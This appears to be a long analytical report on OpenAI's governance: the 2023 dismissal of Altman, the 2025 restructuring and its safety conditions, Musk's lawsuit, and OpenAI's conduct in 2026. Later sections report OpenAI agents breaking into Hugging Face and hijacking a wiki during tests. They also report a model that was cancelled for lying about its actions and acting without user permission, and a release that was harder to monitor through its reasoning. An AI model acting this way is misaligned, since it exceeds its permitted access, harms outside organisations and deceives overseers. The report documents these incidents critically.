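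The evidence is thinner than that summary suggests. The board relied partly on a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for its three independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had not asked Jason Kwon what he had actually said, although Kwon's supposed legal opinion was the point at issue, and he had not spoken to several other people named in the memo. He said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also said that in 2023 he had believed he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but had since realised that his knowledge was only second-hand.

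Murati later gave sworn testimony about what Altman had told her, which supplied part of what the memo lacked. But the directors acted in 2023 on the evidence they had then. WilmerHale's published summary contains nothing about GPT-4 Turbo.

Most of these witnesses had some reason to slant their accounts. Toner had fallen out with Altman in October 2023 over a paper she co-wrote that criticized OpenAI, and Sutskever and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board. Altman's job and reputation were at stake. Sutskever, by contrast, stood to lose from anything that damaged the company, since he estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He still confirmed that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year.

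### What is still in dispute

Whether safety had anything to do with the dismissal depends partly on what counts as a safety concern. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from worries about product safety or the pace of development, but Toner's testimony refers often to safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but no longer believed what Altman told them about OpenAI's safety checks. Such distrust is a safety problem for a board that has to rely on management for its information about safety.

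A second dispute concerns Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He said he opposed it and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner has publicly denied arranging the call and disputed that the others supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. Both agree that the call took place. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles. If Sutskever is right, the directors were at least willing to hear about handing the company to a rival, which would make the staff's alarm easier to understand.

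### Did the structure fail, or did the directors?

One argument is that nonprofit control failed because it held only as long as neither funders nor staff objected. The directors had no investors to answer to, no equity to protect and undisputed authority to dismiss Altman. Yet the staff and the main funder, neither of which had a vote, reversed the decision in four days.

Microsoft put forward 14 names for the board, according to Lopatto (2026), and only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, ever became a director, some months later. The nonprofit kept its legal control, and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman kept his seat. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that Microsoft installed a board of its own. But the kind of person on the board did change. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience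 of those they replaced.

A lot of evidence supports the other reading, that the board had a sound power and used it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors chose the person who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman as interim chief executive, apparently without making sure that she would support his dismissal. Within two days she was working to reverse it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misreports it, even if the model turns out to be safe. The directors could have made that argument publicly in November 2023, with dates and names, but they didn't.

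Secrecy protected the directors' vote to dismiss Altman but left them without allies afterwards. Better preparation would also have carried risks. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Warning Microsoft or canvassing senior staff might well have alerted Altman, and publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati, who was still working at OpenAI.

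Better preparation would not have removed the risk that dismissing Altman would destroy OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered, in effect, that it could be consistent. Her point matters because a board that will never risk the company can't win against people who are able to empty it of staff, though people have treated the remark as reckless. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which Toner would be right, but he did not think this was one. An argument about candour and a disputed review of one model was probably never going to persuade enough people that it was.

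The first reading explains why even a careful board might have lost, and the second explains why the dismissal collapsed so fast. Both suggest that dismissal is a poor tool for enforcing a particular safety promise, because its consequences are so severe. If the directors doubted what Altman told them about safety reviews, they could have ordered the Deployment Safety Board to report to them directly, or required their own approval for each major release. Neither step would have given hundreds of employees a reason to leave. Toner and McCauley both testified that Altman resisted oversight, so he might have resisted this too. But if he had defied a formal board resolution, the directors would have had a reason for dismissing him that they could publish.

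## OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit. In October 2025 OpenAI finished a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, attached conditions to the restructuring, many of them about safety. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued over its move away from nonprofit status, but lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late.

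According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case published by FindLaw, OpenAI's founders agreed that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to make it open source, and that OpenAI would not be organised for anyone's private gain. They also agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

A promise to everybody is hard to enforce because no particular person has an obvious right to complain. In Delaware, the attorney general therefore represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

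### What the Foundation kept

OpenAI's first public restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Documents in Musk's case show that Altman had shared an earlier plan with Microsoft in February 2022, and that one of its aims was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they pressed OpenAI, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

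OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise capital and attract talent. Its founders were already worrying in 2017 that donations would never pay for AGI, so OpenAI did not invent this reason to justify the restructuring. But a need for capital explains only why investors should get ordinary shares, not why the nonprofit should give up control. Investors eventually got ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept control, so the money evidently did not depend on ending that control.

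The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company beneath it is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

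The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, since its 26% stake would not normally be enough for control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds those shares. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain decisions, including changing its mission, selling the company and amending its governance guidelines.

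The Foundation can also remove directors, but neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement describes that power as "sole", although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that both powers were exclusive. If other shareholders can remove directors too, they could oust one who kept blocking releases, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board give up the nonprofit's Class N shares, so the nonprofit's control depends on the board choosing to keep them.

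### The safety terms

California's memorandum is a signed agreement, while Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" on almost the same conditions. The most unusual condition is that OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest", although directors of a public benefit corporation must otherwise balance different interests.

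In the earlier pathogen example, delaying a dangerous model would have cost the company $400 million. Under the rule, OpenAI Group's directors could not count that loss to stockholders as a reason to release the model. They could still argue that the company needs the revenue to pursue its mission, or that the model will cure more people than it harms.

The rule's scope is also unclear. The memorandum applies it to everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, which Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, highlighted in its November 2025 assessment. The committee can therefore probably bring a disputed decision under the rule by taking it up. OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security" outside the committee's work.

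The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the conditions require it to stay there. It oversees how all of OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This independence from the thresholds is valuable because management could loosen them. But halting a release does nothing about models that are still in testing, such as those that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so the committee would have to require other measures for those.

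A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must also give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to send the contract to California but does not have to publish it.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Zico Kolter, who was chair when the deal closed, may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had come to doubt what Altman told them about safety reviews. The new rules give Kolter the same information as the company's directors, although much of it will still come from management.

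Several other terms are meant to help the Foundation do its job:

- **Staff and resources:** OpenAI Group must provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree.
- **Independent directors:** a majority of OpenAI Group's board must be independent, but that board itself decides whether a director's outside interests are a problem.
- **Public reports:** OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation.
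- **Meetings:** senior people at the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year.

The attorneys general rely on advance notice to protect these arrangements. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts, and California can hire experts to study the notice at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

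After receiving notice, California would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court, but it could not veto a change itself. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The list of changes requiring 21 days' notice does not name the mission-only rule. But OpenAI promised that rule in the memorandum, which neither side can end without the other's written consent, so California could presumably sue if OpenAI dropped the rule. On the first section's scale of forms, these safety commitments have moved from company policy to something close to a contract with a government, which a future chief executive could not cancel just by announcing it.

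### What the SSC did in the first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's trial on May 12, 2026. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), written by lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models. He also said that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

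This is more than the 2023 board managed on any particular release, and it happened without a revolt. The evidence would be stronger with dates, model names and lengths of delay, because accepting a one-week delay in a quiet month shows less commitment than waiting three months while a rival launches. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays did little harm to the business.

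In September 2026 Not For Private Gain also rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 terms. The table gives the ratings that bear most on safety.

| Term | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
| SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The contract is secret |
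| Only the mission counts on safety | Potentially noncompliant | Safety incidents during the year |
| OpenAI Group supplies staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for oversight |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Nobody appointed yet |
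| Annual public report | To be determined | Not published yet |

Eight of the 20 ratings are "presumed compliant", which in practice means that outsiders have seen no sign of a breach and have no way to look for one. The harshest ratings also rest on indirect evidence. The Hugging Face incident suggests that OpenAI supervised its models badly, but bad supervision doesn't prove that anyone put stockholders first. Showing a breach of the mission-only rule would require meeting minutes or a witness.

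The complaint about staff is stronger, because a committee that can stop a release needs people to advise it on when to do so. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that anyone at the Foundation works full time on overseeing the company, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may only have been describing the division of work loosely.

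### Two boards with mostly the same members

The OpenAI Report Card, published around the deal's first anniversary, grades OpenAI much more harshly on the same commitments. The campaigners who produced it had written to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". By their count, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

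The other nine, including Altman, supervise a company that they also direct. If the Foundation had to decide whether to replace OpenAI Group's board, most of those voting would be judging themselves. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which OpenAI Group's compliance officer helps to deliver, but this seems unlikely to change many votes.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This defense has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards know the business, whereas a wholly separate Foundation board would depend even more on management for information. The two roles are also supposed to coincide on safety, where both boards must consider only the mission. They conflict more on borderline questions, such as whether something counts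 as a safety issue, or whether the Foundation should give up some of its rights to help a stock market listing. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

The second director outside OpenAI Group's board is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing one. His appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board. California's memorandum specifies "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair (NFP means the nonprofit), and OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, both suggest that an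 existing director would leave OpenAI Group's board, which would have reduced the overlap by one. OpenAI instead added a new director and left everyone else in place. Bonta may well be content with that, and Christiano is probably more useful to the SSC than a reassigned executive would have been.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

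The Report Card suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI probably did want the good publicity. But it also gave him a seat and a vote on the SSC, and he could do the company a great deal of damage by resigning in protest. That makes the appointment a more credible signal than another policy document. The other members can still outvote him, and he may be unable to tell the public why.

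### The missing word in the mission

The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The mission on OpenAI's website is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". Not For Private Gain nevertheless rated OpenAI compliant with its promise to keep the mission unchanged, because it found no public updates to the mission since the restructuring.

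Both can be right, because California's memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI can shorten the public version without changing that document. When Jennings announced her decision, her office described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The SSC's powers don't depend on the word either.

Dropping "safely" from the mission could still affect the board's decisions. Directors deciding a safety question must consider only the mission, and the shorter version gives them less guidance. A director who favours a quick release will find it easier to argue that speed benefits humanity if the mission doesn't include the word. The change also lost OpenAI some trust for no obvious gain.

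### Altman's outside investments

Evidence from the Musk trial drew attention to OpenAI leaders' shares in companies that do business with it. According to the Report Card, Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine such companies. The largest stake it lists is about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold Cerebras equity. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

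The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

The Report Card calls this self-dealing. Owning part of a supplier does not prove self-dealing, since the contract may have been good for OpenAI and the people with stakes may have stayed out of the decision. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot check.

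Altman's investments matter for safety commitments because slowing down would probably reduce their value, even if OpenAI's own shareholders were willing to wait. OpenAI buys more chips and electricity when it trains and sells more models. The mission-only rule excludes "any other interest" from safety decisions, which on its face covers a director's own portfolio, but no one can observe which interests a director has in mind. Directors with a conflict usually recuse themselves, which a chief executive can't easily do whenever the board discusses how fast to grow.

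### What Musk said OpenAI had promised him

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and the rent on its offices until September 2020. In 2017 the founders discussed how to raise more money, and the three besides Musk leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. On September 20 Musk wrote that they should either go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment.

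Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who then worked for Musk. In early November, after further assurances, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they turned OpenAI into a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

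The notes are bad for Brockman because they show him doubting assurances that Musk was relying on. They are weaker evidence of a plan, since OpenAI created its for-profit arm some 16 months later, in March 2019, and put it under the nonprofit's control. Altman's email is also a weak promise. His enthusiasm for a structure in September could fade by spring, and Musk had asked for a commitment but did not get one in those words.

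Musk sued in August 2024. By January 2026 he had four main claims left against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman:

- **Breach of charitable trust:** he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, and it had broken them.
- **Fraud:** Altman and Brockman had reassured him while secretly planning a for-profit company.
- **Constructive fraud:** they had breached a duty that the trust created.
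- **Unjust enrichment:** OpenAI had kept a benefit it obtained under an implied agreement.

Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

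The fraud claim is the most instructive one for safety promises, because California law treats a promise as implying that the speaker intends to keep it. A promise made without that intention can therefore be a false statement of fact. A chief executive who sincerely promises to delay dangerous models, then changes course two years later when rivals catch up, has not committed this kind of fraud. To win, someone who relied on the promise would need evidence of intent like Brockman's notes, and few executives keep such records.

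### Whether a donor can enforce a charity's promise

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, or "standing", because a donor gives up control of a gift. Californian courts once left the enforcement of charitable trusts to the attorney general alone. In 1964 the state's supreme court opened it to others with a "special interest", such as trustees, partly because depending on one official did not work well. In 2005 an appeal court let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles failed to appoint a qualified person to a professorship in heart surgery that the donor had endowed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing, relying on both cases and on a standard legal reference that now lists donors among those who may sue.

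OpenAI also pointed out that much of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money and keeps only the right to advise on where it goes. The judge answered that Musk had used that right to send the money to OpenAI. Ruling otherwise would have made many charitable gifts harder to enforce.

Musk had standing, but he also needed a trust to enforce. A gift to a charity creates a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Whether Musk had attached his two conditions was a question of fact, and the evidence was mixed. In March 2025 the judge called it "a toss-up" when she refused to block the restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into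 a for-profit company. In February 2018 he had suggested attaching it to Tesla, his car company, which would serve as its "cash cow", according to FindLaw.

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. The January ruling was more favorable to donors than that, but they are still better off with a binding contract. Musk could have avoided most of this argument with a signed page setting out the two conditions, and OpenAI would have had good reason to sign it in 2016, when he was among its largest donors.

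### A verdict about dates

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day, May 18, and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The fraud claims were no longer part of the case by then. Because the jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline, they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

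A claimant has only a few years to sue after he discovers the wrong, or should have discovered it. The limit is three years for fraud and two for unjust enrichment, so a fraud claim filed in August 2024 would fail if Musk should have known of the wrong by August 2021. OpenAI could point out that Altman sent Musk the draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and that Musk himself wrote publicly in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

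Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. In his 2019 message, Altman said investors "should never expect a profit", yet the cap on their profits was above $250 billion. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk this. Musk claimed that he understood the full extent of the changes only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public.

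Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", which made it harder for him to answer the argument that he had sued too late. The more suspicious he had been, the earlier the time limit for suing began to run, and the harder it was to maintain that he had believed Altman's reassurances. Anyone who watches a company move away from a promise in small steps faces a similar problem. Suing at the first step looks petty because little has changed, but by the time the change is large, the deadline may have passed.

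According to The American Bazaar, Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that the evidence of a broken trust was strong and that no one had ruled on it. That is true, but the appeal looks difficult because the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026), and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits.

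The attorneys general had an easier task than Musk. They acted before the restructuring took effect, so they had no deadline to argue about, and they did not have to prove that anybody had lied. They also wanted the nonprofit to keep control and the SSC to keep its power to stop a release, which would be more useful to the public than damages. Musk could at least point to $38 million in donations and an exchange of emails. A member of the public who has only relied on OpenAI's statements about safety has made no gift and has no trust to enforce, and so depends on the two attorneys general to act.

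## Sam Altman's changing statements and OpenAI's conduct in 2026

Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. In 2025 he told the Senate that a system of government approval would be "disastrous", and in 2026 he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down on its own. Over the same period, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". These promises are easier to check than his opinions on regulation because they commit OpenAI to providing specific things.

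### What Altman told the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. His written testimony was more modest. In a passage that Warren and Trahan quoted in a letter to him, he called for "an appropriate set of safety requirements", including internal and external testing before release.

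The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued for federal policies instead of a patchwork of state laws. Digital Trends reported that two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that the company's push for federal rules was not in good faith. Kwon's argument was at least consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked Congress to act. But Congress had passed no such rules, so preferring them placed very little constraint on OpenAI.

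Altman testified again at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race on May 8, 2025. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and Altman still wanted some federal rules. But two years earlier he had proposed an agency to license powerful AI. Licensing is a form of prior approval, so he had turned against his own proposal.

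The main argument at the hearing was competition with China. China was already a competitor in 2023, but by 2025 its models had come closer to the American ones. Washington also had a new administration with little interest in licensing. The narrower gap is a reason to reconsider whether licensing is good policy, while the change of administration is only a reason to stop asking for it. Nobody could have blocked Altman's change of position, because a chief executive's testimony about what the law should be does not bind the company.

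### Has OpenAI slowed down before?

Altman briefed the Security Council on September 23, 2026. He said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He gave no example in the remarks she reported, but several cases fit:

- **GPT-2, 2019:** OpenAI released this early language model in stages over about nine months because it worried about misuse.
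- **GPT-4, 2022–23:** the company spent more than six months testing the model before it came out.
- **Open-weight model, 2025:** Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, citing extra safety tests, and OpenAI released it the following month.
- **The Safety and Security Committee's requests:** these are the two delays that Zico Kolter described at Musk's trial.

In all these cases OpenAI postponed a release, but none of the delays is known to have slowed work on the next model. The GPT-2 and GPT-4 delays also did little to hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because it had no rival close behind. Altman's claim is therefore true in a weak sense, but it would mislead his audience if they took it to mean that OpenAI had slowed the development of more capable AI.

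Better evidence came five days after the speech, when Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

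OpenAI named the model, gave specific reasons, and gave up a product more capable than anything it was selling. But it probably gave up less than it seems. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers have little use for an agent that misreports what it has done. OpenAI said it would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, so the cancellation delayed a release without slowing development.

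In the same speech, Altman set a much stricter standard. He said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control. Two weeks earlier, Paul Christiano had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year. If Christiano is roughly right, Altman's standard would require the whole industry to stop training its most advanced models. Altman did not announce a stop, so his statement is better read as an aspiration than as a rule OpenAI follows.

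### The computing pledge and the disbanded teams

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise was smaller than it sounds, because the 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The team was due that amount over four years. If OpenAI's capacity then grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total. The pledge therefore became easier to keep every time OpenAI bought more chips.

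Even so, OpenAI apparently did not keep the commitment. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he said his team had been "struggling for compute". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI then set up the Safety and Security Committee, made up largely of existing board members.

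In the summer of 2024, Senator Schatz's office sent OpenAI questions about its safety practices. On August 1, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and that it had said so in July 2023. The 2023 promise was for research on controlling superintelligence, while "safety efforts" could include testing products or filtering harmful requests. The new version may be more generous in one respect, since it seems to refer to all of OpenAI's computing power and not just what it had in 2023. But Altman presented a revised promise as the old one, and without a published breakdown outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has met either.

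OpenAI has since disbanded two more teams. In October 2024 it broke up the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and moved its members elsewhere. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 and which had six or seven people. The company called this routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company, and made the team's leader its chief futurist.

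There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers around a company, since they can influence products more easily from inside the teams that build them. But a separate team has a leader who can complain publicly if it doesn't get the computing power the company promised, as Leike did. Once the team is split up, no particular group has a claim to that computing power.

### Hugging Face and what followed

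In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI did.

The order of disclosure looks bad for OpenAI, but Representative Casar's office noted that the intrusion apparently happened several days before OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI then let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. METR published its findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own account. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' complaints that the investigators had too little time and access. Even so, OpenAI made a real concession by letting METR report on an embarrassing failure while it was still news.

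OpenAI handled another incident worse. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki. Their work suggested that OpenAI had known by June, according to questions Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent the company on September 9. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Altman conceded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." At the Security Council, he had called for rapid incident reporting, which OpenAI could have started on its own months earlier.

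Altman made his most specific promise of the period on September 12, shortly after Anthropic had announced something similar. He called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026). OpenAI staff and journalists took this as a commitment to provide that access. On September 29, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

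Developers can often catch a model planning something harmful by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race into models that nobody can monitor this way. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged in its technical document that the model was harder to monitor. Pachocki had made no promise about that model, so the release wasn't a breach. But OpenAI had evidently decided to accept some loss of monitorability, and Blumenthal's office asked why it had done so within weeks of the Hugging Face incident.

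### Three dismissals

Around the time Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Wang managed safety programmes.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups with oversight roles at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The three described how colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, stop making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

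OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

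Each of the three gave a different account of what had led to the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and said board members and senior executives knew about it.
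- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Korbak and Balesni don't deny that they shared information with outsiders, and Wang doesn't deny that she opened the email, but they dispute whether they broke any rule in doing so. All three also deny leaking information about Astra's design to The Information, a news site. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Fortune's questions, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says the company told him.

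Korbak and his co-authors concede that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation. That makes it more plausible that someone crossed a line in good faith, and it makes OpenAI's statement that the policies were clear less credible, at least in Korbak's case.

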